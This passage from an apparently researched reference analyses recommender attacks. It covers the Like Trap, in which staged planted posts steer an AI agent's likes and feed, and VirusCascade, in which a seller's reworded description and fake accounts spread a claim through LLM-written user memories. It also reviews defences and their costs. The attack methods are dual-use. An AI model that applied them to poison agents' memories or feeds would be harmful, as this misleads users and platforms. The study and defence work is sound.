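Xing and colleagues measured which posts the agent saw and which it liked. In the first section's terms, these measurements cover exposure, acceptance and one kind of consequence (a changed feed). They didn't test whether the agent later followed a scammer, repeated a falsehood or gave its owner a distorted summary of the news.

The planted posts were also harmless. The language model that wrote them had instructions to keep the topic, names and claims of the ordinary posts it started from. A last-stage post's embedding was further from the profile, but the post could still be about the same subject as a first-stage post. The nurse's feed in the example above moves from night shifts to an investment offer, a much bigger change than the researchers tested. They describe a version of the attack that aims at a chosen final post, which would be closer to the example, but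 the results they report are for the version without one.

The harder version might not work, because a chain that changes the subject needs posts the agent will like at every stage, and the agent chooses according to its owner's profile. In the tests, planted posts further from the profile did less well. When the researchers moved the last stage from 0.12 below the cut-off to 0.20 below it and also started the chain lower, the number of last-stage posts that entered the pool fell from 20 to 13, and the number the agent liked fell from 12 to 8.

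The attack could still be useful as a first step. Research on corrupting an agent's memory or misleading it with planted text usually assumes that the agent has already read the text, and the Like Trap is a way to get that text into the agent's feed. A single harmful post might be enough, and an attacker who needed only one could make it a first-stage post and skip the later stages. Those stages are worth the effort only if the harmful content can't be made to look like something the owner cares about.

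### Changing the scoring rule

The simplest change is to give past likes less weight. If w is the weight of the like history, the reasoning behind the fourth condition gives a lower bound of

c ÷ (1 + w × (1 − c²))

With a cut-off of 0.8, the bound is 0.59 at the normal weight of 1, 0.29 at a weight of 5, and 0.75 at a weight of 0.2. The last two stages of the example, at 0.7275 and 0.68, are below the bound for a weight of 0.2, so they could no longer hold their places through likes alone. The simulation showed an effect in the same direction, with the later stages arriving later at that weight.

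A stricter change would choose the 100 candidates by their similarity to the profile and use the likes only to rank them. No number of likes could then lift a post over the cut-off, though posts would still move up as others left the pool. But the recommendations would get worse. A nurse who takes up cycling and likes posts about it would see few more of them until she mentioned cycling in her profile. The attacker exploits the same loop that a recommender uses to learn about new interests, so any rule that weakens the attack this way will make the feed slower to adapt.

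Counting the posts an agent ignores would be a defense with fewer drawbacks. The tested rule learns only from likes, so a planted post's score doesn't fall even if the agent ignores it nine times. Real systems often use more information. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* reports that the ranking formula Twitter published gave a high weight to the predicted chance of negative feedback, such as a user marking a post as uninteresting. VK's friend recommender treats an ignored suggestion as a failure. Since the six models ignored between 77% and 92% of the planted posts they were shown, a rule that lowered the score of posts resembling the ignored ones should slow the chain considerably. It would also lower the scores of ordinary posts, because the agents ignored most of those too. The benefit would therefore depend on planted posts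 resembling one another more than ordinary posts do, which the third condition requires.

A platform could also ask people what they want to see. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that uses surveys of users' interests in addition to likes and watch time. This would help against the Like Trap only if the agent's owner answered the survey herself. If the agent answered it, the platform would collect the same preferences it already gets from the agent's likes.

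## VirusCascade: a claim that spreads between simulated users

In some experimental recommenders, the agents are part of the recommender itself, whereas the agent in the Like Trap ran a person's account on an ordinary platform. A language model plays every customer and every product, and each of these agents has a written memory. Hao and colleagues published an attack on such systems in September 2026, ahead of a security conference in March 2027. In the attack, a seller rewords one product's description and runs a few accounts, and the recommender may then copy his claim into the memories of customers who have never dealt with him.

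### Memories in plain English

Most recommenders describe a user with a list of numbers. *AgentCF* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2023) instead gives each user and each CD a memory written in text. A user's memory might begin with a sentence about enjoying CDs, and a CD's memory with its title and genre. The language model makes recommendations by reading the memories of the user and the candidate CDs, then ranking the candidates.

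The memories become more detailed through a process called collaborative reflection. The software replays real customers' histories, taken from Amazon reviews, one item at a time:

1. It offers the user's agent two CDs, one that the customer really chose next and a popular one that they didn't.
2. The agent picks one and explains why.
3. The software checks the pick against the customer's record. If the agent was wrong, the language model rewrites the user's memory and that of the CD the customer really chose, so that the two match better.
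4. These steps repeat until the agent picks correctly or reaches a limit of two rounds.

In the paper's example, an agent that likes both guitar rock and dance pop picks a Prince collection, but the real customer had chosen *Highway to Hell*. The language model changes the agent's memory to favour classic rock and reject pop. It also updates the memory for *Highway to Hell* to say that the album suits fans of energetic guitar music.

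When another customer's agent considers the album, it reads that addition, so one person's taste can affect the memories of others. Zhang and colleagues showed this by giving one agent an unusual preference, which spread to agents with similar histories. They presented this as a strength, since recommenders are supposed to learn from similar users, but a seller's claim could spread the same way.

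These systems are still small. Zhang and colleagues simulated only 100 customers at a time because each step requires paid calls to a language model. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommenders built from agents, treats their use at industrial scale as an open question.

### Four planted phrases

Before testing the attack, Hao and colleagues checked whether a planted claim would last and spread. They added one artificial user to an AgentCF system with 100 real customers' histories. They wrote four rare phrases into its memory, including "emotionally charged" and "unforgettable performances", and deleted it after the first of five rounds. Then they counted how many of the other memories contained at least one of the phrases. The results are averages over ten runs:

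| Rounds since a user picked up a phrase | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users whose memory still contained one | 78.0% | 81.7% | 79.3% | 81.6% |
| Users observed per run | 30 | 29 | 18 | 2 |

Hao and colleagues compare these rates with a baseline of 2%, which is the share of all users whose memories contained one of the phrases in a run without the artificial user. The 78% is a share of only the users who already had one, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A fairer baseline would be how long an ordinary phrase survives in a memory. The language model receives the old memory when it writes the new one, so many harmless phrases may last just as long.

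The evidence that the phrases spread is better. The share of users who had picked one up grew from 2% in the first round to 38% by the fifth, although the artificial user was gone after the first. Based on the user counts in the table, the share was 18% by the second round, 29% by the third and 30% by the fourth, so the spread nearly stopped in the fourth round before it resumed.

Users further from the artificial user were also less likely to pick up the planted claim. Hao and colleagues checked whether each user's final memory contained language that matched the claim. It did for 33.6% of the 12 users who shared a CD with the artificial user, 25.8% of the 25 users one step further away, and 6.7% of the remaining 63. In a control with the same artificial user and purchases but no planted claim, the figure was zero in all three groups. This is the strongest result in the paper because it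 shows that the claim itself spread and that the purchases alone weren't the cause.

These shares add up to about 15 of the 100 users, far fewer than the 38 who had picked up a phrase at some point. Many memories seem to contain a few of the words without the claim behind them. The recommendations also changed little. Hao and colleagues define drift as the average change in rank within a user's list. It was 0.397 for the nearest group, which is less than half a place on that definition.

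The experiment also gave the artificial user an advantage that a real attacker wouldn't have, because the researchers wrote directly into its memory.

### A new description and five accounts

In the attack, the seller can edit his product's description and controls five accounts for every 100 genuine users. He can't see any memories or write reviews. He first works out what people like about the most popular products, such as comfort or durability, and rewrites his description to claim similar qualities. His accounts then interact with popular products before moving on to his, in an order that looks like a natural change of interest. One of the paper's examples goes from a chair to a lumbar cushion to the seller's product.

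Suppose the product is a useless sleep aid, and the new description recommends it to people who work nights. When the five accounts buy it, the language model may add to the product's memory that shift workers value it. If a real nurse later buys it, the model may add an interest in products for shift workers to the memory kept for her, and may then add the same idea to the memory of the next product she buys.

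Hao and colleagues tested three versions of the recommender on four categories of Amazon products. AgentCF ranks products using the user's latest memory, AgentSEQ adds the memories of products the user bought earlier, and AgentRAG adds relevant notes from the user's older memories. The table shows the share of users who had the seller's product in their top 20, with the best of ten other attacks in brackets:

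| System | CDs | Films and TV | Car products | Musical instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCF | 0.374 (0.091) | 0.240 (0.150) | 0.270 (0.180) | 0.758 (0.586) |
| AgentSEQ | 0.465 (0.071) | 0.300 (0.270) | 0.550 (0.480) | 0.869 (0.566) |
| AgentRAG | 0.545 (0.380) | 0.380 (0.230) | 0.350 (0.300) | 0.788 (0.556) |

The paper's headline figures, 0.384 for VirusCascade and 0.199 for the strongest alternative, are averages of the first two columns. Across all four columns, the averages are 0.491 and 0.322.

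The large differences between categories may come from the choice of products. Nearly all the exposure figures for CDs and musical instruments are whole multiples of 1/99, which is what one product and 99 users would give. If each column depends on a single product, the attack may have done well on instruments because that product was easy to promote.

### Compared with a shuffled list

Each user's list contained the item the customer actually chose next and 99 others picked at random. Hao and colleagues don't explain how the seller's product got into the list, but they presumably added it, since in the best case it must have been there for at least 87% of users. If the system sorted the 100 candidates at random, the product would be in the top 20 for 20% of users. The headline result is therefore not quite twice as good as chance, and the strongest alternative does no better than chance.

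In the top ten, VirusCascade averaged 0.116 on CDs and films, compared with 0.10 for a random order. It mostly moved products into places 11 to 20, which few shoppers may look at.

Chance is only a rough baseline, since an obscure product may do worse than that without any attack. Hao and colleagues don't report exposure without an attack, but an earlier paper, *Get the Agents Drunk* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of what it might have been. That paper tests DrunkAgent, an attack that disrupts updates to a product's memory, on the same three types of recommender. It uses lists of ten, so the top two places correspond to the top 20 of 100. With AgentCF and no attack, a CD was in the top two for 11% of users, and products in two other categories for 5% to 6%. If VirusCascade's products started that low, the attack achieved more than the comparison with chance suggests.

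But some products may have started much higher. With AgentSEQ and car products, nine of the ten other attacks scored between 0.31 and 0.48, including one whose accounts chose their other purchases at random. The simplest explanation is that this product already ranked well, which would make VirusCascade's 0.550 a modest gain.

The comparison with DrunkAgent is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues reported that DrunkAgent put a CD in the top two of ten for 41% of AgentCF's users. Hao and colleagues used a newer language model and their own adaptation of the attack, and it put a CD in the top 20 of 100 for only 1%. Either change could explain the difference.

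The recommender was weak even without an attack. Its top 20 included the item that the customer really chose next for only 25% to 27% of users on CDs and 31% to 38% on films. The attack hardly changed these rates, which Hao and colleagues count in its favour because a platform monitoring recommendation quality wouldn't notice anything. But on CDs, the recommendations were already only slightly better than a random order, so they couldn't get much worse.

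A real shop would also have many more than 100 candidates. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) calls testing against a random sample of other items a "common and severe flaw" because it makes a high rank easier to reach. The full CD dataset contains 73,713 items, so a CD that ranked 20th among 100 random ones would rank around 14,700th among all of them.

The attack weakened as the system grew. When Hao and colleagues kept the five accounts but raised the number of users to 500, average exposure on CDs fell to 0.124, about twice DrunkAgent's but below the 0.20 expected by chance. On a network of five million people, an attacker would need 250,000 accounts to keep the share at 5% of users.

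### Did the claim need to spread?

VirusCascade's main tests measure only the product's ranking, not how many memories contained the seller's claim. They therefore don't show that the product rises because the claim passes from user to user, as the attack's name suggests. The language model also reads the product's own memory whenever it ranks the product, so a persuasive text there could raise the product's rank for everyone without changing any user's memory.

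In the first of three other relevant tests, Hao and colleagues let the system run for 20 rounds after the accounts' activity had ended. Exposure declined, though some of the effect remained. It should have grown for a while if the claim had kept spreading and had driven the ranking.

In the second test, products had fixed descriptions and no memories. It's hard to see how the seller's accounts could then influence other users, since users don't read each other's memories. Exposure on CDs fell sharply, for example from 0.545 to 0.202 with AgentRAG. On films, it hardly changed, from 0.240 to 0.220 with AgentCF and from 0.380 to 0.390 with AgentRAG. So the products' memories seem to have mattered for CDs, while the new description may explain most of the result for films.

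The third test removed one part of the attack at a time. With AgentCF on the CD data, exposure fell from 0.374 to 0.071 when the seller kept his original description, and to 0.131 when he used the new description but his accounts interacted with random products. Hao and colleagues conclude that the planned order of purchases mattered more than the description in most cases. For the top 20, the order mattered more in all three systems on films but in none on CDs.

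The film results are puzzling because the accounts' behaviour seems to matter a lot in the third test but hardly at all in the second. One possible explanation is that random purchases do harm by adding reasons to the product's memory that don't suit it, which can't happen with a fixed description.

A direct test would freeze the genuine users' memories before the attack and let only the products' memories change. If the attack still produced the same exposure, it wouldn't depend on the claim spreading between users.

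### Four defences

Hao and colleagues tried four existing defences on the CD data. ONION deletes words that make a text read unnaturally, and Fraudar looks for suspiciously dense groups of accounts and products. The other two, TrustRAG and A-MemGuard, check the memories. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that first looks for clusters of texts typical of an attack, then has the language model judge which of the remaining texts are malicious. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), A-MemGuard compares the reasoning that different memories lead to, looks for memories that stand out, and stores the failures it finds as lessons.

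| Defence | VirusCascade's average top-20 exposure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.461 |
| Fraudar | 0.320 |
| A-MemGuard | 0.225 |
| ONION | 0.220 |
| TrustRAG | 0.138 |

Three of the four defences brought exposure close to chance or below, though Hao and colleagues describe the remaining exposure as "non-trivial". TrustRAG did best, and it didn't seem to harm the recommendations. When there was no attack, the top 20 included the real next item for 32% to 42% of users with TrustRAG, compared with 25% to 27% without a defence.

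That improvement is also a reason for caution. Each defence changes how the recommender works, so some of the drop in exposure may have nothing to do with catching the attack. Hao and colleagues advise against comparing results across defences. A seller who knew which filter a shop used could also adapt his description to it, and the paper doesn't report a test of this.

Deleting the seller's accounts may not undo the damage. In the experiment with the planted phrases, the claim continued to spread after the researchers removed its source. A shop can correct an inflated count of co-visits by subtracting the fake accounts' visits. But a memory is a single text that the language model keeps rewriting, so nobody can easily tell which account a sentence came from. The shop could rebuild all the memories from its purchase records without the fake accounts, but it would have to pay for every call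 to the language model again.

### Nobody chooses the product

VirusCascade doesn't meet this reference's definition of a user-mediated attack, because no genuine user makes a harmful connection. The seller edits his own description and uses his own accounts to make the planted purchases, which is ordinary data poisoning. The claim then spreads through the recommender's written models of its customers. The customers do nothing when these models change, just as they do nothing when a conventional recommender changes the numbers that represent them.

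In the Like Trap, by contrast, the platform records the agent's likes as its owner's. In Hao and colleagues' system, even the simulated customers don't determine what the records contain. After an agent picks a product, the software corrects the agent's memory to match what the real customer did before the attack existed. Of the steps in the chain from the first section, the tests measure exposure in a simulation but not acceptance.

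There is only poor evidence that the agents' changed memories show how real customers would respond. On CDs, the agents' memories were little help in predicting what the customers they stand in for would choose next. Simulated users can also behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the people they represent. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, found that simulated users with a higher activity setting interacted with items that didn't match their tastes in order to keep browsing.

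The study's only human participants were 20 volunteers who judged product descriptions. They flagged 21.9% of VirusCascade's descriptions as manipulated, compared with 19.3% of the originals. VirusCascade's descriptions were therefore hard to tell from the originals, but the volunteers weren't shopping, so their answers don't show whether anyone would buy the product.

The attack could become user-mediated in a working shop. If the recommender showed the sleep aid to a nurse and she bought it, her purchase would be a genuine connection caused by the attack, and the next round of reflection could copy the claim into her memory.

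## What the cases share and where they differ

In this table, "measured" means researchers counted something, "assumed" means they fixed it in advance, and "unknown" means nobody has published a figure. The first three rows show classic attacks for comparison.

| Case | What the attacker placed in the system | Who made the connection | Exposure | Acceptance | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
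| Fake co-visits | Visits by software to pairs of items | The attacker | Measured as places in public lists | Unknown | Unknown |
| Altered product images | A doctored picture | Nobody | Measured on stored data | Unknown | Unknown |
| Profile pollution | False entries in real users' histories | The attacker, in the user's name | Measured | Unknown | Unknown |
| Facebook friend suggestions | Address lookups and a fake profile | The user | Unknown | Unknown, but 0.05% to 0.35% of targets responded in a month | Unknown |
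| Socialbots | Fake profiles that sent friend requests | The attacker asked and the user agreed | Not applicable, since no recommender was needed | Measured, 19% to 79% | Measured in Vancouver, as personal data exposed |
| TikTok in Romania | Coordinated posts, comments and paid videos | Real users, in unknown numbers | Total views known, the campaign's effect on them unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
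| LiSA | Five fake accounts per target | A fixed rule | Measured in simulation | Assumed to be 100% | Measured as wrong labels |
| The Like Trap | 200 posts in five stages | The user's AI agent | Measured in simulation | Measured for agents | Measured as a changed feed |
| VirusCascade | A new product description and five accounts | The attacker's accounts | Measured in simulation | Unknown | Unknown |

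None of the cases measures how often people who saw a manipulated recommendation accepted it. Laboratory researchers run the recommender themselves, so they can count how often it shows an item, but they have no people to respond. Live platforms have real users, but the company keeps the records of what it showed them.

### Who creates the harmful record

In data poisoning and evasion, the attacker creates the harmful record himself. Yang and Gong's software made the fake co-visits, and Liu and Larson's merchant altered his own photograph. In a user-mediated attack, a genuine user creates the harmful record, for example by sending a friend request to the fake nurse.

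This limits what a platform can do afterwards. It can delete a fake visit without asking anyone, but deleting a friendship overrules a user who chose it and may want to keep it even after a warning.

Yang and Gong criticise profile pollution as hard to carry out on a large scale because it relies on forged browser requests. A user-mediated attack needs no forged requests, so its scale depends on how many people see the suggestion and how many of them act on it.

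In VirusCascade, the attacker's accounts make the purchases, but the recommender's own language model writes the harmful sentence into a customer's memory. Hao and colleagues call this "reflection laundering" because the planted claim then looks like a genuine preference.

### When the harm occurs

An evasion attack works as soon as the trained model scores the altered input. Poisoning works only after the system has learned from the false records, which took one to two days for fake co-visits. A user-mediated attack also depends on when people act, and requests to the accidental Facebook account kept arriving for months.

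The delay gives the platform time to withdraw a suggestion before anyone clicks it, which prevents the connection. Even after a connection, a scammer needs time to turn a friendship into a fraud, so the platform may have a second chance to intervene. With LiSA, the platform doesn't get that second chance, because the target's label can change the next time the classifier runs, even if the attacker does nothing more.

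### What counts as success

The percentages in the different experiments measure different things. Liu and Larson's strongest attack put a product in the top five for nearly 60% of users. After the LiSA attack, the classifier mislabeled 48.0% of the targets in the Facebook network, compared with 11.7% before it. In the attack on Facebook itself, the most successful profile received requests from 0.35% of the people targeted. This last figure is by far the lowest of the three, but it is the only one that counts actions people took.

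Yang and Gong argue that more exposure could lead to more clicks and eventually to purchases. That's reasonable, but they didn't count purchases. Their "user impression" measure still captures only exposure, though it improves on counting the lists in which an item appears. It gives more weight to appearing beside a popular item, since more people visit that item's page.

Exposure also depends on the period over which researchers count it. In the Like Trap, the recommender draws ten posts at random from 100 candidates, so a single planted candidate has a 10% chance of appearing in any one round. Xing and colleagues give a general approximation for a feed of this kind, in which the number of posts shown is the square root of the number of candidates:

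chance that the feed contains a planted post ≈ planted candidates ÷ √(all candidates)

With two planted candidates, this gives 2 ÷ 10 = 20%, close to the exact 19%. Exposure also depends on how many rounds we count. A single planted post has a 10% chance of appearing in one round, but an 88% chance of appearing at least once if it stays among the candidates for 20 rounds.

### What a detector can see

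A detector can look for forged interactions in a poisoning attack and for an altered input in an evasion attack. In a user-mediated attack, the harmful record is accurate, so a detector has to look for the bait or for unusual patterns in how people respond. Irani and colleagues point out that an account that waits for requests gets past filters designed to stop unwanted contact. But the account may have looked up thousands of addresses, and it receives requests without sending any, so a detector could look for those signs. The bait in LiSA is a group of accounts with no friends outside the group, and in the Like Trap it is many posts that closely resemble one another.

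Bait can be hard to recognise. Hao and colleagues measured the perplexity of VirusCascade's product descriptions, meaning how unpredictable the text is to a language model. Ordinary CD descriptions averaged 28.8, VirusCascade's scored 32.2, and those of the earlier attack DrunkAgent scored 49.9. A filter strict enough to catch VirusCascade by perplexity alone would also reject many ordinary descriptions, since some of them scored as high as 90.

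The attack may become easier to notice as it grows. With AgentCF and the CD data, increasing the attacker's accounts from 3% to 12% of the number of genuine users raised the product's exposure from 0.171 to 0.433. Meanwhile, the share of customers whose real next choice was in the top 20 fell from 0.260 to 0.205. A platform that monitored this share might notice the drop, although in a test with 100 users the drop is only five or six people.

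### Where the categories overlap

A poisoning attack can continue through users' own choices. In the camping shop, the lantern had 120 co-visits with the tent and 500 views after the attacker added 100 fake co-visits, and it ranked third on the tent's page. If 150 real customers then click on it there, each click adds a genuine co-visit and a genuine view. The lantern's score rises to 270 ÷ 650 = 0.42, which moves it into first place if the counts for the other items stay the same.

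If the shop finds and subtracts the attacker's 100 fake co-visits, the score falls to 170 ÷ 550 = 0.31. The lantern is still first, just ahead of the sleeping bag at 0.30, and real customers made all the remaining co-visits. Even 76 real clicks would have kept it in third place. It therefore makes more sense to classify the individual records than the whole attack.

LiSA can be classified as evasion or poisoning, depending on when the platform trains its models. Zhang and colleagues describe evasion as tampering with a model's input when the model is in use, and poisoning as tampering with its training data. If the platform trained its classifier before the target linked to a fake account, the new link is an altered input, as in evasion. If the platform retrains afterwards, the link becomes training data, as in poisoning. LiSA's attacker prepares for retraining by training his own stand-in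 models on networks that already contain the fake accounts.

Xing and colleagues call the Like Trap "poisoning", but the recommender in their tests never retrains. It applies a fixed formula to a changing list of likes, so the attack looks more like evasion, except that the agent supplies the altered input. They note that recommenders based on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, can be trained and are therefore vulnerable to poisoned training data. With such a recommender, the agent's likes could first alter the input and later, through training, the model itself.

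In Romania, the distinction between attacker and user is also unclear. Many of the accounts that promoted Georgescu belonged to real supporters who followed a plan. If such a supporter's comment led a stranger to follow Georgescu, both people acted freely. This looks like an attack because the coordination and, in some cases, the payment were hidden.

### How much depends on acceptance

LiSA's error rate of 48.0% in the Facebook network assumes that every target accepts the top three suggestions. Suppose instead that a share p of the targets accept all three and the rest accept none. Those who accept none keep the normal error rate of 11.7%, so the overall rate in per cent is

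error rate = 48.0p + 11.7(1 − p) = 11.7 + 36.3p

If half the targets accept (p = 0.5), the error rate is 29.9%. At the best Facebook profile's acceptance rate of 0.35% (p = 0.0035), it is 11.8%. Among 1,000 targets, the attack would add 363 errors if everyone accepted, about 180 if half did, and about one at the Facebook rate.

The Facebook rate is only a rough stand-in for p, partly because the two have different denominators. In the formula, p is the share of people who accept the suggestions they see, whereas the 0.35% is a share of everyone targeted, including people who never logged in that month or didn't notice the profile. LiSA's results already account for missed exposure, since only 50.4% of the targets had a fake in their top three, so using 0.35% for p counts missed exposure twice.

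The correction could be small or large, depending on how many of the Facebook targets saw the profile:

| Share of Facebook targets who saw the profile | Acceptance among those who saw it | LiSA's error rate at that acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.35% | 11.8% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 7% | 14.2% |

At 5%, the attack would add about 25 errors per 1,000 targets, 20 times as many as at 100%. We can't tell from the Facebook experiment which row is right.

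The settings also differ. The Facebook rate comes from people who saw a profile with an attractive photograph around 2010. LiSA's targets are pages, each page gets three suggestions, and the attacker designs the fakes to suit an algorithm rather than to appeal to people. The Facebook rate also covers only one month. If 0.35% of the remaining targets responded every month, about 4.1% would have responded after a year, which would put LiSA's error rate at 13.2%.

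The socialbot experiments give a better denominator because the attackers knew whom they had asked. The formula gives an error rate of 18.7% at the 19.3% acceptance rate for strangers in Vancouver, and 33.2% at the 59.1% acceptance rate for friends of the bots' new friends. But these acceptance rates are probably too high for suggestions, which are easier to ignore than a friend request that waits for an answer.

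The formula is also a simplification. Zhang and colleagues tested node injection with all, half or a tenth of the links succeeding, so their results can be used to check it. For the Facebook network and the GCN classifier, a straight line between the error rates for no links and all links predicts 41.6% when half succeed, but the measured rate was 43.9%. On the other four networks, the straight line was too low by about three to five percentage points. The general picture still holds, but small differences between predicted rates are not reliable.

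A bigger problem is that people who accept strangers may not be typical targets. In Vancouver, users with more friends were more likely to accept a bot, and a fake friend affects their classification less. In the simple classifier from the first section, suppose an account with two friends averages 0.8 for medicine and needs at least 0.7 to keep its "health worker" label. Three fake friends that never mention medicine would lower the average to 0.4. If the account had 50 friends and the same average, they would lower it only to 0.76, and the account would keep its label. The formula would then overstate the harm, because the people most willing to accept strangers would be the hardest to misclassify.

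People may also accept some suggestions and reject others, which the formula doesn't allow. A page manager who recognises the genuine suggestions and ignores the fake one isn't harmed.

### Limiting what can trigger a suggestion

A platform can intervene before the suggestion, before the user accepts it, or after the connection exists. LiSA's result shows how these stages combine. Targets that linked to a fake were about 72 percentage points more likely to have the wrong label, so

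extra errors = exposure × acceptance × 72 percentage points

With exposure at 50.4% and acceptance at 50%, this gives about 18 points. Halving any one of the three terms reduces it to nine, and halving all three leaves about two. In this calculation, halving exposure helps a platform as much as halving acceptance, so it can choose whichever burdens honest users less.

Irani and colleagues propose requiring strong evidence of acquaintance, such as friends in common. This would reduce exposure and stop both the Facebook lookups and LiSA's isolated fakes. The rule would mainly disadvantage new members, who have no friends on the site yet. It would do little against a fake nurse who had already made friends at a hospital by sending requests.

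Limiting lookups is less disruptive than removing them but easier to get around. Facebook's limit on addresses per request didn't stop the researchers, and neither did the CAPTCHAs it showed to accounts that sent requests too quickly. When Facebook later removed searches by phone number and e-mail address, honest users lost them too.

For products and posts, the trigger may be a view, a like or a comment. Each restriction affects some honest users:

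- If a shop bases its lists on purchases instead of views, fakery costs real money, but new products and slow sellers have less chance to appear.
- If a video site shows view counts as ranges, an attacker has less to work with. Viewers and creators lose the exact number.
- If a feed chooses its candidates only by a user's profile, likes can't bring in the Like Trap's later stages. The user's new interests won't bring in new posts either, until she updates her profile.
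- If TikTok discounts coordinated comments, it also reduces the reach of volunteers who sincerely support a candidate.

The tests against VirusCascade suggest that it matters which kind of evidence a platform checks. Fraudar, which looks for suspicious groups of accounts and products, reduced exposure least. With AgentSEQ, it lowered exposure only from 0.465 to 0.424, perhaps because five accounts don't form a very conspicuous group. TrustRAG, which filters the memories, lowered it to 0.152. Hao and colleagues checked whether the recommendations stayed accurate, but not how often TrustRAG removed an honest seller's text. Since the filter looks for clusters of similar texts, it might remove those of honest sellers who use the same stock phrases.

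### Adding friction before acceptance

Friction is anything that makes a user pause before making a connection, such as a warning, a question or a puzzle. Each pause inconveniences honest users only slightly, but the inconvenience adds up because they see far more genuine suggestions than fake ones.

Suppose a platform makes a million friend suggestions, of which 1,000 are fake. Users accept 10% of the genuine suggestions and 1% of the fake ones. Suppose also that putting a warning on every suggestion would prevent half of the harmful connections and 5% of the genuine ones. The warning would then prevent five harmful connections and 4,995 genuine ones, or about 1,000 genuine connections for each harmful one.

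Now suppose the platform can identify the most doubtful 1% of suggestions, which contain 800 of the fakes, and shows the warning only on those. The warning then prevents four harmful connections and also prevents 46 friendships, or about 12 for each harmful connection. These numbers are invented, but they show why friction needs a reasonably good detector, though not one accurate enough to justify blocking anyone.

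MORPH-x, the Purdue team's program for advising people about friend requests, would need a change to work against user-mediated attacks. It questions a stranger who sends Ann a request. If a recommender suggests the stranger and Ann sends the request herself, the program would have to question Ann first. Honest users would then have to answer questions about people they already know, and someone who wants to meet new people might have no good answer.

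Irani and colleagues' CAPTCHA would appear when someone accepts a suspicious incoming request. In the attack they describe, the attacker accepts the request, so the victim wouldn't notice anything. Honest people who receive many requests, such as a popular teacher or a local politician, would have to solve the puzzles too.

The owner of an AI agent can add the friction. In the Like Trap, far fewer planted posts got in from below the cut-off when the agent was told to look for variety. That instruction wouldn't suit an owner who wants her agent to follow one subject closely. An owner could also approve every like herself, but then she'd have to read the posts, which is the work she gave to the agent.

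An agent could also be instructed to distrust persuasive touches, such as a sentence suggesting expertise. GPT-5.4-mini liked 18.4% of planted posts with such a sentence, compared with 6.0% of ordinary posts, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because the two groups also differed in other ways. With this instruction, the agent would also like fewer posts by real experts who mention their qualifications.

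### Giving new or doubtful ties less weight

After a connection exists, the platform can let it count for less. Íntegro does this with friendships that involve a likely victim of fake accounts. The same idea would work in the simple classifier for health workers. The target and her two friends have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the fake friend has a score of 0. At full weight, the fake lowers the average to 0.6 and the target loses her label. At a weight of 0.1, the average is

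(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.1 × 0) ÷ 3.1 = 0.77

and she keeps it. Any weight up to about 0.43 would be enough.

If the platform gives every new tie a low weight, it will be slow to recognise real changes. A nurse who becomes a teacher and befriends her new colleagues will keep the "health worker" label for longer. Defending against the Like Trap by giving past likes less weight has the same drawback.

Reducing the weight of doubtful ties only, as Íntegro does, spares most users but can make the victims look suspicious themselves.

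These measures protect the platform's software more than its users. A low weight can preserve a label or keep a fake account out of further suggestions, but it doesn't stop a scammer from writing to his new friend or seeing her profile. Exposed personal data was the harm the researchers measured in Vancouver. To limit that harm, a platform would also have to restrict what new friends can see, which would inconvenience people who connect to exchange contact details.

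A recommender with written memories may have no separate tie to weaken. Hao and colleagues repeated their test of planted phrases with more common wording. Between 69% and 76% of the users who picked up a common phrase still had one in later rounds, compared with 78% to 82% for rare phrases. In 3% to 17% of the rare-phrase cases, depending on the round, the language model had also added its own reasoning, which a search for the original wording could miss. A shop could restore every memory to its state before the attack, but it would then lose whatever the system had since learned about honest customers.
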